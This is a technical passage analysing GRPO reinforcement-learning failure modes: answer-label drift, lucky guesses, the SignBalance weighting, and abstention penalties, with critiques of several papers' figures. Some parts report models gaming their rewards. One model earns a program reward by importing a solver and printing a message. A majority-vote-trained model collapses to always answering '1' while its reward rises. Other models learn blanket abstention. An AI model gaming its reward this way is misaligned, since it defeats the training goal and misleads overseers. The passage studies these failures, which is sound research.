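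A designer who wants to keep the division can apply the weights afterwards, to the advantages. Park, Kim and Ro (2026), in *TARS*, do this for models that identify species and farm pests in photographs, where some classes have over ten times as many training images as others. They found that ordinary GRPO did not reliably improve recognition of the rare classes and sometimes made it worse than before reinforcement learning. Their method multiplies the advantages for each class by a weight based on how rare the class is and how often the model got it wrong before GRPO. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this improved both the rare-class and overall scores on all four of their benchmarks.

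In the yes/no example, a weight of 4 on "no" puzzles and 1 on "yes" puzzles would cancel the drift, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. The weights that Park and colleagues use would be too small to do this. They divide each class's score by the median across classes and set a minimum weight of 1. With two classes, the median is the average of the two scores, so no weight can exceed 2. For a policy that starts at q = 0.5, their formula at its full-strength setting gives weights of 1 for "yes" and 1.6 for "no". The net push toward "yes" falls from 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48, so about four fifths of the drift would remain. The method suits tasks with many classes, for which they designed it.

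Training for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, would also limit the drift. A blind policy maximises its average pass@2 on this task at q = 0.8, because a second "yes" is useless when the first was wrong. For pass@3 the best value is q = 0.67. The policy would still be guessing, but it would give the rare answer often enough that at least 83% of groups of eight would be mixed. Matrenok and colleagues show that multiplying the reward on each problem by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the success rate of the best attainable policy, has the same effect as training for pass@k. In their experiments on competition mathematics, models trained this way usually improved slightly less on single tries than ordinarily trained models but did better when allowed many tries. Those problems have open numerical answers, so the results don't show how well the method would work on yes/no puzzles.

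### Class quotas in practice

A designer can also leave the rewards alone and balance the answers, as in some of the graph datasets, by giving each correct answer a fixed quota. In experiments from May 2026, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, compared training with and without such quotas on three sets of long documents:

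- ContractNLI asks whether a confidentiality agreement supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it.
- ICLR Review asks whether a machine learning conference accepted a paper, given the reviewers' comments.
- MIMIC Readmission asks whether a patient returned to hospital, given the summary written at discharge.

They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on worked examples, repeating those with rarer answers until every answer was equally common. They then applied GRPO with eight rollouts per document. The reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which is equivalent to 1 and 0 after standardisation.

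At the start of GRPO, only 19% to 29% of the documents produced a group with both right and wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues therefore sampled about six times as many documents as they needed, with a fixed quota for each correct answer, and discarded the groups in which all eight rewards were equal. Each batch of 16 had eight documents for each correct answer, or six, five and five when there were three possible answers. If too few mixed groups remained to fill a quota, they added random documents with the same correct answer.

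The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the separate answers.

| | ContractNLI | ICLR Review | MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the rarest answer | 11% | 37% | 22% |
| Mixed groups at the start | 19% | 22% | 29% |
| Macro-F1 before GRPO | 0.817 | 0.821 | 0.620 |
| With quotas and filtering | 0.851 | 0.825 | 0.652 |
| With filtering only | 0.857 | 0.823 | 0.586 |
| With quotas only | 0.841 | 0.817 | 0.645 |

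The quotas mattered only on MIMIC, where the split of 78% to 22% is close to the one in the calculation. Without them, the model predicted readmission for only 6% of patients, and its macro-F1 was 0.586, lower than before GRPO. The model had nearly collapsed to always answering "not readmitted", but it still had some skill. Always giving that answer would score about 0.44, and predicting readmission for a random 6% of patients would score about 0.47.

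The model without quotas had nearly stopped predicting readmissions, but it scored higher on one measure of its explanations. Zhou and colleagues scored how well each sentence of the model's reasoning agreed with evidence from the patient's record, and the score was 0.080 without quotas and 0.057 with them. They attribute the difference to reasons for a negative answer being easier to match with the evidence. A developer who relied on this score would have preferred the model without quotas.

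ContractNLI has an even rarer answer, at 11%, but removing the quotas did no harm there, probably because the model could already do most of the task, as its macro-F1 of 0.817 before GRPO suggests. When the model consistently answers correctly on a document, its eight answers agree, so the group doesn't push it towards any answer. On MIMIC the model was often uncertain, so the frequency of each answer had more influence. Skewed answers are therefore most dangerous on tasks that the policy can't yet solve, as is usual early in training on hard puzzles.

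The experiments don't show that ordinary GRPO would have collapsed on MIMIC, because the run without quotas still discarded uniform groups and Zhou and colleagues report no run that used neither measure. In the yes/no example, discarding uniform groups keeps the drift from slowing much. At q = 0.99, the push is down to 6% of its initial strength in an ordinary batch, but stays at about 70% if the trainer replaces every uniform group with a mixed one. Zeng and colleagues use a similar filter in RLVE, so puzzle training could easily combine skewed answers with filtering.

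When Zhou and colleagues used quotas without the filter, they saw a milder problem, in which the model swung between giving one answer too often and giving the other too often. A batch with equal numbers of each answer may still have more mixed groups for one answer than for the other, and only mixed groups affect the policy. With both quotas and the filter, the model reached its best score three to five times faster.

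All these results come from one training run per setting, so differences of 0.006 or less, as on ContractNLI and ICLR Review, mean little. The difference of 0.066 on MIMIC is more convincing, especially since the 6% prediction rate is in the direction that the calculation predicts. A puzzle generator can easily meet quotas, because it can keep sampling until it has enough puzzles with each answer.

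### Collapse to "1" without an answer key

A policy can also converge on a single answer that is almost never correct. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (August 2026) report such a case in *Don't Peek at the Answer*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 mathematics problems without using the correct answers. They had the model produce eight solutions to each problem and rewarded those whose final answer matched the most common answer among the eight.

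By the last 50 steps, the model answered "1" nearly every time, although only about 2.4% of the correct answers were 1. During training, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, the same accuracy the model would get by always answering "1".

The correct answers played no part in the drift here, because the reward goes to whichever answer the policy gives most often. Each update then makes that answer more common. Ye and colleagues argue that the effect spreads across problems because the same parameters produce all the answers, so raising the probability of "1" on some problems raises it on others. Once every rollout gives the same answer, all the advantages are zero and the reward provides no signal to change the policy.

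Suppose a blind policy answers "yes" with probability q, whatever the puzzle. With correct labels and a 50/50 split, the average push on the policy is zero at every q. If the group's majority vote replaces the correct label, the average push is zero only at q = 0.5. A policy at q = 0.6 will usually produce more "yes" than "no" answers, so training will drive q towards 1. At q = 0.4, training will drive it towards 0. Unlike drift from skewed answers, this drift cannot be prevented by balancing the puzzles, because the policy's initial preference sets the direction.

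The collapse affected the final answers much more than the reasoning. In one example, a model trained by majority vote had to find a curve's two vertical asymptotes and add their values. It correctly derived −2/3 and −1 and added them to get −5/3, but then gave "1" as its answer. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, which increases with each word that departs from what the original model would usually write. Changing a one-word answer adds far less penalty than changing a long argument, and the reward depends only on the answer. The same is true of a yes/no verdict, so skewed labels could also lead a model to give a verdict that contradicts its own sound argument.

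Their remedy is to leave the answer out of the update, so that the reward changes only the reasoning before it. They also made the reward proportional to the share of votes for an answer and added comparisons between pairs of solutions. With these changes, training remained stable and the model averaged 35.2% over nine benchmarks, compared with 32.6% for majority voting at its best point before the collapse and 35.6% for training with correct answers. Training was also stable with a quarter of the usual update on the answer, but the model slowly got worse with half and quickly collapsed with three quarters.

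Ye and colleagues did not test this on yes/no tasks with skewed but correct labels. On such tasks, it would stop the update from directly reinforcing the word "yes", but on four puzzles in five the update would still reinforce whatever reasoning led to that word.

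## Weighting lucky guesses less: the SignBalance experiments

In GRPO, a correct rollout gets its largest weight when most of its group is wrong. That makes sense if the policy has found a rare valid argument, but on a multiple-choice question the group's only correct rollout may be a lucky guess. In *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance, a weighting that limits how much a lone correct rollout can count.

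### Splitting success into reasoning and guessing

Wang and colleagues split the probability p that a rollout is correct into two parts:

p = p_r + (1 − p_r)p_g

Here p_r is the probability of reaching the answer by reasoning, and p_g is the probability of being right when reasoning fails. With four options and random guessing, p_g is 0.25. A policy that solves 10% of such questions by reasoning is right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5% of the time, so less than a third of its correct answers come from reasoning.

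In Wang and colleagues' main example, a policy answers a four-option question 16 times. Guessing would give four correct rollouts on average. If only one is correct, the policy has done worse than an average guesser, yet GRPO gives that rollout a weight of √15, or about 3.87. Each correct rollout would get 1.73 if four were correct, and 1 if half were. Wang and colleagues call the part of the weight that comes from guessing the "spurious advantage". The example is fairly extreme, since a pure guesser gets exactly one of 16 right in only about 5% of groups.

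Solving the equation for p_r gives (p − p_g)/(1 − p_g), the chance-corrected score with p_g as chance. Wang and colleagues use this to estimate that guesses make up 53% of an untrained model's correct answers on AQuA, a set of five-option algebra questions.

The estimate assumes that a model whose reasoning fails picks an option uniformly at random. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, had already separated sound from flawed reasoning in a similar way, but with a more detailed guessing term. They give a model with flawed reasoning a probability of (1 − λ)s + λ/n of being right, where n is the number of options and λ is the weight given to random guessing. The term s measures how strongly the model prefers the correct option despite its flawed reasoning. It is high when the wrong options are easy to rule out, so the true p_g can be well above 1/n.

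GRPO can give some lucky guesses a large weight and still favour solving over guessing on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that GRPO makes valid reasoning more likely, provided valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. For the policy that solves 10% of four-option questions, a solved rollout gets an average advantage of about +1.44 in a large group, while a guessed rollout gets about −0.16 because three guesses in four are wrong. Lucky guesses add noise and weaken the signal, but they don't reverse it unless the policy can't solve anything.

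### How much free-form answers cluster

Guessing can also work on questions that aren't multiple choice if the same answers keep coming up. Wang and colleagues extracted 7,399 answers from the training half of MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, and sorted them into 11 types by form, such as small whole numbers, fractions and algebraic expressions. They classed five types, covering 55.95% of the problems, as "bounded", meaning that a random answer of the right type has at least a 0.5% chance of being correct. The share of bounded answers falls from 69.2% on the easiest problems to 45.9% on the hardest.

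The bounded share of 55.95% is too high by their own threshold, a 0.5% chance of guessing the answer. It includes 1,701 problems whose answers are medium-sized whole numbers. They count 201 possible answers for these, so the chance of guessing one is 1/201, or 0.498%, which reaches 0.5% only after rounding. The share also includes problems whose answers are simple fractions with numerator and denominator up to 20. They count about 100 such fractions, but there are 470 if negative ones are included, so the chance of guessing one is about 0.2%. Without these two types, the bounded share is 25%.

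Always answering "2" would score 2.69%, close to the 2.4% that Ye and colleagues' collapsed model got by always answering "1". Wang and colleagues report that sampling uniformly from the ten most common answers scores 20.6%. This can't be right, because guessing blindly can't score higher than always giving the most common answer. The 20.6% must be the share of problems that have one of those ten answers, and sampling among them would score a tenth of that, about 2.1%.

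The combined share still matters for GRPO because each group has many chances to include a lucky guess. If a policy guessed uniformly among the ten answers, at least one of its 16 rollouts would be correct on about 17% of the problems. Answers in MATH do cluster, but guessing succeeds far less often there than on a four-option question.

### How SignBalance sets the weights

Wang and colleagues build their method in three steps, starting from rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

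1. Standardise the correct and wrong rollouts separately, subtracting each class's own mean reward and dividing by its own standard deviation.
2. Replace the result with a constant, so that each correct rollout gets +c and each wrong one −c.
3. Keep +c for correct rollouts, but give each wrong one −c × n⁺/n⁻, where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of correct and wrong rollouts in the group.

As written, the first step does nothing useful. All correct rollouts have the same reward, so subtracting their mean gives zero, and the same is true of the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report test scores for this version that differ from the untrained model's, so their code probably doesn't follow the formula.

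The third step makes the positive and negative weights in a group cancel, as they do in GRPO. The table compares the two methods for groups of 16, with c = 1, as in the experiments.

| Correct rollouts | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | SignBalance, correct | SignBalance, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +1 | −0.07 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1 | −0.33 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +1 | −3 |
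| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +1 | −15 |

Wang and colleagues describe the size of their weights as independent of the group's composition, but this is true only of correct rollouts. A lone wrong rollout gets a weight of −15, nearly four times its weight in GRPO.

In every row, the SignBalance weights are the GRPO weights multiplied by √(n⁺/n⁻). The relative weights of rollouts within a group are therefore the same as in GRPO, and a lucky guess still gets the same weight as a solution to the same problem. SignBalance changes how much each problem counts, giving more influence to problems the policy usually solves and less to those it usually fails. By the formula in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a problem's effective weight under SignBalance is the share of its rollouts that are correct.

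There is a reasonable case for this on multiple-choice questions, where success rate is a rough guide to how much reasoning took place. If a policy is right on a quarter of its tries at a four-option question, it may be guessing every time. If it is right on three quarters, the equation above implies that reasoning produced 89% of its correct answers. The drawback is that the policy learns less from hard problems, including those where its rare successes come from reasoning.

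### Results on mathematics tests

Wang and colleagues trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on about 7,500 MATH problems for up to 1,000 steps. They used no logic-puzzle generator. They compared SignBalance with GRPO and six other reinforcement learning methods on eight tests, four of which they classed as having bounded answers. The table includes DAPO, the strongest of the other methods.

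| Test | Class | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | SignBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Open | 47.23% | 49.89% | 48.82% | 49.66% |
| MATH-500 | Open | 48.40% | 56.60% | 55.40% | 53.60% |
| Minerva | Open | 8.46% | 6.25% | 6.25% | 8.46% |
| OlympiadBench | Open | 10.25% | 7.07% | 8.48% | 8.83% |
| MMLU mathematics | Bounded | 52.54% | 52.94% | 55.88% | 54.14% |
| SAT-Math | Bounded | 59.38% | 65.62% | 71.88% | 71.88% |
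| AQuA | Bounded | 31.89% | 29.53% | 36.22% | 35.43% |
| AMC | Bounded | 6.02% | 6.02% | 7.23% | 10.84% |
| Average | | 33.02% | 34.24% | 36.27% | 36.61% |

SignBalance has the highest average and beats GRPO on all four bounded tests, but it loses three points on MATH-500, the test closest to the training data.

Some of these tests are very small. The SAT-Math scores of 71.88% and 65.62% correspond to 23 and 21 right answers out of 32, the size of the SAT set in *Llemma* (2023), a paper on a mathematical language model. A few other methods' scores fall halfway between two such fractions, so they may be averages of two runs. With 32 questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of about eight points, which is larger than the gap between the two scores. The AQuA scores are stronger evidence because they correspond to 90 and 75 right answers out of 254.

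The AMC scores correspond to nine and five right answers out of 83. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for AIMO Validation AMC* describes a set of that size, made of multiple-choice competition problems rewritten so that each answer is a whole number. If Wang and colleagues used this set, their fourth bounded test isn't multiple choice. The scores of 6% to 11% support this, since random guessing among four or five options would get 20% or more.

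The average weights every test equally, so two SAT questions and four AMC problems account for nearly 60% of SignBalance's lead over GRPO. Across all the tests except OlympiadBench, SignBalance answered 18 more questions correctly out of about 3,200.

The results also depend on which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, is reported. For each method, Wang and colleagues report the one with the best average on these same eight tests. They show SignBalance ahead of GRPO for most of training on three of the bounded tests, so its lead doesn't come from one lucky checkpoint. But they don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, so the lead could still be due to chance.

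The size of the AQuA gap seems to depend on the checkpoint. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report that GRPO averaged 2.26 points above the untrained model on AQuA over its last 30 checkpoints. That puts its average at about 34.2%, well above the 29.53% in the main comparison and close to SignBalance's 35.43%.

### Larger models

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen2.5-3B-Base on eight mathematics tests, mostly with free-form answers. SignBalance averaged 43.78%, compared with 42.80% for GRPO, and scored best on seven of the eight tests. These results support SignBalance as a general method for training on mathematics, but they provide little evidence about multiple-choice questions.

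Even the general result is uncertain, because the baseline scores may come from another team's training runs. *λ-GRPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by a different team, reports exactly the same scores as the SignBalance paper for the untrained model, GRPO and DAPO on all eight tests. Separate training runs would almost never agree on so many numbers. The earlier team trained on 8,523 harder problems for 160 steps and allowed much shorter responses. If the SignBalance team reused those scores, their comparison also reflects differences in training data and settings. The method proposed in *λ-GRPO*, which changes how much long and short responses count, averaged 43.8%, the same as SignBalance.

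They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, with up to four searches per question. They argue that a model can reach the right answer by many routes, including wasteful ones, and that GRPO rewards all of them equally. SignBalance averaged 37.80% on six tests, compared with 36.44% for the best of six earlier search agents. Those agents differ from SignBalance in more than their advantage formulas; StepSearch, for example, also rewards individual search steps. A wasteful search that finds the right answer isn't a guess, so this experiment has little bearing on guessing.

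### Does less guessing explain the gains?

The MATH training problems have no lettered options, so the policy never had a one-in-four or one-in-five chance of guessing correctly during training. SignBalance therefore can't have improved SAT-Math or AQuA by reinforcing fewer lucky guesses among options. At most, it reinforced fewer lucky free-form answers, and this somehow helped the policy choose the right letter.

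DAPO's results also count against the explanation that GRPO's large weights on lone correct answers caused its poor multiple-choice scores. According to the *λ-GRPO* paper, DAPO uses the same standardised advantage as GRPO and differs in how it weights the words of long and short responses. If the explanation were right, DAPO should have the same problem, but it matches SignBalance on SAT-Math and beats it on AQuA and MMLU mathematics.

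The version from step 2 is a more direct test, because its weights of +c and −c don't depend on the group. It scored 71.88% on SAT-Math, the same as the full method, but only 29.92% on AQuA, about the same as GRPO. The full method's gain on AQuA appeared only after step 3 made the weights of wrong rollouts depend on the group again.

Wang and colleagues give two examples in which the GRPO-trained model reasons correctly but picks the wrong letter. In one, it finds that the largest factor of 54,321 other than itself is 18,107 (option C) but answers B. They interpret this as a shortcut learned from rewarded guesses. Since training involved no letters, a simpler explanation is that the small model is bad at matching its result to an option, and the training methods affected this skill differently.

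Guo, Ge and colleagues trained with GRPO on versions of the same multiple-choice question set with two to ten options. On ten-option test questions, Qwen2-7B scored 46.66% after training with two options and 50.07% after training with ten. When the model itself wrote eight extra wrong options for each two-option training question, the score rose to 50.71%. They conclude that matching the number of options in training and testing matters more than making guesses less likely to succeed.

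The plausibility of the wrong options made a larger difference. With two options, the trained model scored 46.98% when the wrong option was the one Qwen2-7B was most likely to choose, but 39.87% when it was the least likely. A random guess would be right half the time in both cases. This suggests that puzzle designers can improve training by making wrong answers more plausible, even when the number of answers is fixed.

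None of these experiments measures how often a model reasons its way to an answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut off a model's written reasoning after each word or word fragment, make the model answer immediately, and measure how much the probability of its final answer differs from the probability after the full reasoning. If the answer is just as likely at the start, the written reasoning contributed little to it.

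Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks with rewards for correct answers. On 19 of them, the answer came to depend less on the written reasoning. The model may have been guessing, or it may have worked out answers without writing down the steps. On tasks where the reasoning contributed little and was too vague for another model to follow, training the model to answer directly gave similar or better accuracy. They then added rewards for reasoning that affects the answer and that another model can follow. Both properties improved, and accuracy was similar to that of ordinary training. Unlike SignBalance, these rewards can treat two correct answers to the same puzzle differently.

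### Blind guessing on yes/no puzzles

SignBalance could make guessing worse on yes/no puzzles. The argument for it assumed that success rate indicates reasoning, but a policy that always answers "yes" has a 100% success rate on every puzzle whose answer is "yes".

The following calculation, which Wang and colleagues do not test, uses the same blind policy as the earlier analysis of drift. It answers "yes" with probability q whatever the puzzle, and the two correct answers are equally common. If k of G rollouts in a mixed group answer "yes", SignBalance pushes the log-odds of "yes" up by k/G when "yes" is correct and down by (G − k)/G when "no" is correct. Averaged over the two kinds of puzzle, the push is half of 2k/G − 1. Since k/G is q on average, the push is approximately

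(2q − 1)/2

This ignores the few groups in which all the answers agree. The push is zero at q = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. A slight initial preference for either answer would therefore grow, even though the puzzles are perfectly balanced.

With 16 rollouts, and counting only mixed groups, the push is 0.10 at q = 0.6 and 0.29 at q = 0.8. A push of 0.29 is about as large as GRPO's at q = 0.5 when 80% of the correct answers are "yes". Balancing the answers stops the drift under GRPO but would not be enough to stop it under SignBalance.

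The reason lies in the quantity each method maximises. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that the choice of advantage determines this quantity, and that for GRPO it is close to the average of arcsin(√p) over the problems, where p is the success rate on a problem. By the same reasoning, SignBalance approximately maximises the average of −log(1 − p). Raising the success rate from 98% to 99% on one puzzle then increases this average as much as raising it from 0 to 50% on another. A blind policy therefore gains more by always giving the answer it already favours than it loses by never giving the other.

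Other researchers have tried the opposite weighting, giving more weight to problems the policy rarely solves. One method in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting* effectively weights each problem by its share of wrong rollouts, the reverse of SignBalance. On arithmetic puzzles that a model could barely solve at first, it reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 74% for GRPO. On MATH, with a model that already solved a fair share of the problems, there was no clear difference.

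*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same weights to approximately maximise the average of log p. On computer-generated mazes, it did better with 16 rollouts per maze than GRPO did with 128. Lucky guesses are rare in mazes and arithmetic puzzles, so a rare success there is usually worth learning from.

On balanced yes/no puzzles, this opposite weighting would push a blind policy back towards q = 0.5. If 80% of the correct answers were "yes", the policy would settle near q = 0.8, as it would if trained for pass@2, and most groups would still contain both right and wrong rollouts.

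## Penalties for wrong answers and the option to abstain

To discourage guessing, a designer can score a wrong answer lower than no answer. The usual scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, where the designer chooses λ.

### When answering pays

If a model's answer is correct with probability p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, while abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore pays only if

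p > λ/(1 + λ)

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls this Chow's threshold, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on recognition errors. The threshold is 80% for λ = 4 and 91% for λ = 10. For λ = 1 it is 50%, however hard the questions are, as *TIAR* (2026) points out.

With k equally likely answers, a uniform guess is right with probability 1/k, and a penalty of λ = 1/(k − 1) makes its average score zero. This penalty is 1 for a yes/no puzzle and 1/3 for a two-person knights and knaves puzzle, which has four possible answers. A five-person puzzle has 32 possible answers, so a penalty of 1/31 is enough to cancel uniform guessing. Someone who guesses from the connectives could solve up to about 24% of five-person puzzles, and cancelling that advantage would take a penalty of about 0.32.

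### Skewed answers need a larger penalty

The formula 1/(k − 1) fails when some answers are more common than others. If "yes" is correct for 80% of puzzles, always guessing "yes" still scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 at λ = 1, and the average falls to zero only at λ = 4. In general, a guess that is right with probability m has an expected score of zero when the penalty is m/(1 − m), which moves Chow's threshold to exactly m. Two nodes in a random 15-node graph are connected 98.6% of the time, so the penalty would have to be about 70. The same formula applies to guesses based on cues. If counting clauses gives the right answer 97% of the time, the penalty would have to be about 32.

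The drawback is that a model should now abstain whenever its confidence is below m, even if it has learned a good deal about the puzzle. Suppose the odds before any reasoning are four to one in favour of "yes", and a model's reasoning leaves it 75% confident that the answer is "no". The odds are now three to one in favour of "no", so the reasoning has shifted them by a factor of twelve. With λ = 4, this model should still abstain, while a model that has learned nothing can answer "yes" with no expected loss.

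A better way to handle this case is to subtract the frequency of the given answer from a 1/0 reward, as described earlier for training without division by the standard deviation. On average, the blind "yes" then earns zero and the 75% confident "no" earns 0.55. Balancing the answers first and then choosing a penalty is simpler still, because λ = 1 is enough for an even split.

### What the penalty does inside a GRPO group

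These calculations concern average reward. In GRPO, the size of the rewards has no effect when a group contains only two different reward values. If correctness is the only reward, λ therefore matters only in groups with at least one correct answer, one wrong answer and one abstention.

The table shows the advantages in a group of eight with four correct answers, three wrong ones and one abstention.

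| λ | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.94 | −0.13 | −1.21 |
| 5 | +0.84 | +0.49 | −1.28 |

With the larger penalty, training makes abstaining on this puzzle more likely instead of less. The effect reverses when λ times the number of wrong answers exceeds the number of correct ones.

On a skewed task, standardising the rewards can completely remove the penalty's effect. Suppose a blind policy answers either "yes" or "I don't know" and never "no". Its rewards are +1 and 0 on a "yes" puzzle, and −λ and 0 on a "no" puzzle, where dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels λ. If 80% of puzzles are "yes" puzzles, the policy drifts towards always answering "yes", as in the earlier example without abstention, even with a penalty of 100. If the algorithm subtracts the group mean but skips the division, the average push towards "yes" is proportional to 0.8 − 0.2λ,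 so a penalty above 4 pushes the policy towards abstaining, as intended.

Che and colleagues prove a related result for policies that nearly always abstain. Most groups of G rollouts then contain at most one answer, which gets an advantage of √(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong. With eight rollouts, that is ±2.65 for any λ. The threshold for answering therefore returns to 50%, regardless of λ. With λ = 4.5, for example, GRPO would train such a policy to answer questions on which it is right 60% of the time, although the threshold under the stated rule is 82%.

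### A penalty among other rewards: SAT-RL

Sun and Meel penalized wrong answers when they trained models on 1,575 of SATBench's yes/no story puzzles. A wrong answer scores −(1 + ε), where ε is a small amount whose value they don't give, and "idk" scores 0. They chose this penalty so that random guessing would score slightly less on average than abstaining. Since SATBench has nearly equal numbers of satisfiable and unsatisfiable puzzles, the penalty also discourages always guessing the more common answer. For questions with n options, they suggest a penalty of 1/(n − 1) + ε.

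The model does not have to work out the verdict unaided. It writes a program that passes the puzzle's conditions to a solver, reads the result and then answers. Three other rewards apply:

- 0.1 for an answer in the required format
- 0.1 if the last program runs without errors and uses the solver assigned to that puzzle, one of five
- 1 if the formula in that program is logically equivalent to the puzzle's original formula

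Before this training, the models learned from about 1,260 worked examples of solver use. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 initially scored 14.1% on the test puzzles, mainly because fewer than a fifth of its responses had a readable answer. It reached 70.0% after the worked examples and 97.2% after reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter version went from 19.8% to 43.3% and then 85.4%. When training rewarded only format, correctness and working programs, the larger model reached 83.5% and the smaller one 69.1%.

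The larger model also improved from 33.9% to 59.9% on Enigmata, a collection of other puzzles. Most of these puzzles require a full solution, such as a completed grid, so lucky guesses can explain little of that gain.

Sun and Meel removed several parts of the method in turn, but never the penalty.

| Training of the 9-billion-parameter model | Correct verdicts | Equivalent formulas |
|---|---|---|
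| Full method | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| No assigned solver | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| No reward for an equivalent formula | 91.2% | 80.6% |
| No worked examples | 54.9% | 48.1% |

Without the equivalence reward, the model sometimes earned the 0.1 for a working program by importing a solver and printing a message. Correct translation matters so much because the solver then supplies the verdict, so the model doesn't have to guess. In the first three rows, accuracy is within about a point of what it would be if every equivalent formula led to the right verdict and half of the remaining verdicts were right by luck. For the full method, this expected accuracy is 94.0% plus half of 6.0%, or 97.0%. The match doesn't prove that the model guessed, since a faulty formula can also produce the right verdict by accident, but it gives no sign that the penalty had stopped the model from guessing.

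None of the improvement can therefore be credited to the penalty. Sun and Meel report no abstention rates, and their test prompt doesn't mention "idk". The penalty may even have worked mainly by widening the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong verdict from 1 to just over 2, which gives the verdict twice the weight of the equivalent formula. Because the other rewards vary within a group, this gap affects the advantages even if no rollout abstains. A run with a 1/0 reward for the verdict and everything else unchanged would show whether the wider gap helped.

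### Reinforced Hesitation on knights and knaves

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested the penalty more directly. They first gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade-school mathematics problems and simply told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which was as high as 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, and none ever abstained on a set of medical questions.

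They then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with the +1, 0, −λ reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They used 80,000 knights and knaves puzzles with five to seven people for training and another 10,000 for testing. A third of the puzzles were hard, with nested statements such as an "if" inside an "if and only if". They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so that the size of the penalty could affect training.

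They trained a separate model for each of six penalties. The table combines figures from several of their tests, so the rows don't add up exactly.

| λ | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 84% | about 15% | almost never | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 77.5% | 2–3% | 10% of easy, 60% of hard | 95% |
| 2 | 67% | at least 62% | under 2% | 5–10% of easy, 60–95% of hard | 97% |
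| 5 | 83% | at least 62% | under 2% | 5–10% of easy, 60–95% of hard | at least 97% |
| 10 | 91% | about 66% | under 1% | about a third overall | over 99% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | 0% | always | – |

A caption in the paper's appendix gives error rates of 10% to 15% for the two largest penalties. Those rates can't be right for λ = 10, because errors on 10% of puzzles would lower the average reward by a full point, and the model averaged at least 0.55.

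The penalised models answered less often and solved fewer puzzles on a single try, but they were good at choosing when to abstain. Compared with λ = 0, the model trained with λ = 1 gave about 13 percentage points fewer wrong answers and 6.5 points fewer correct ones. About two thirds of its abstentions therefore replaced errors, whereas only about one in six would have if it had abstained at random. With λ = 10, more than half of the abstentions replaced correct answers.

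Mohamadi and colleagues checked this directly on competition mathematics, using a larger model. The unpenalised model correctly answered 88.5% of all problems, compared with 33.6% of those on which the λ = 1 model usually abstained and 75.2% of those on which the λ = 10 model did.

An abstention often meant only that one attempt had failed. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the λ = 1 model again after each "I don't know", up to 64 times, it solved 92.5% of the knights and knaves puzzles, abstained on 0.5% and got about 7% wrong. It was right on about four in five of the puzzles it answered only on a retry. The λ = 0 model reached 88% by majority vote over repeated tries. Unlike pass@k, the retry rule doesn't depend on the correct answer, so the model could achieve 92.5% in use. The penalty had trained the model to abstain when an attempt failed, which is useful but different from solving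 more puzzles on the first try.

Response length probably explains some of the hesitation. Responses could have at most 4,096 tokens (words or word fragments), and before training about 90% of the responses to hard puzzles reached this limit, compared with 25% for easy ones. The penalty for an unfinished response was 1.5λ, more than for a wrong answer, so giving up early was the safest choice on any puzzle that needed a long argument. In a sample of 44 abstentions, 59% cited time or effort, and only 14% came after the reasoning had got stuck.

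Blind guessing was hardly a problem in this experiment, because a five-person puzzle has 32 possible answers and even λ = 1 is a far larger penalty than is needed to deter guessing from the connective cue. The results show that a penalty can teach a model to recognise its own failed deductions, but not how it would work on a yes/no task with skewed answers.

### Models that learn to abstain always

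The main objection to heavy penalties is that a weak model may learn to abstain on everything. The λ = 20 model did this, and the λ = 10 model abstained on 97% of easy puzzles at one point in training before it recovered.

Constant abstention can be the right response to the reward. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained the same small model on medical multiple-choice questions. It got about half of them right without a penalty, but abstained on 99.6% of them with λ = 10. Abstaining was reasonable, because even the most cautious of the other medical models was right on only 87% of the questions it chose to answer, below the 91% required at λ = 10.

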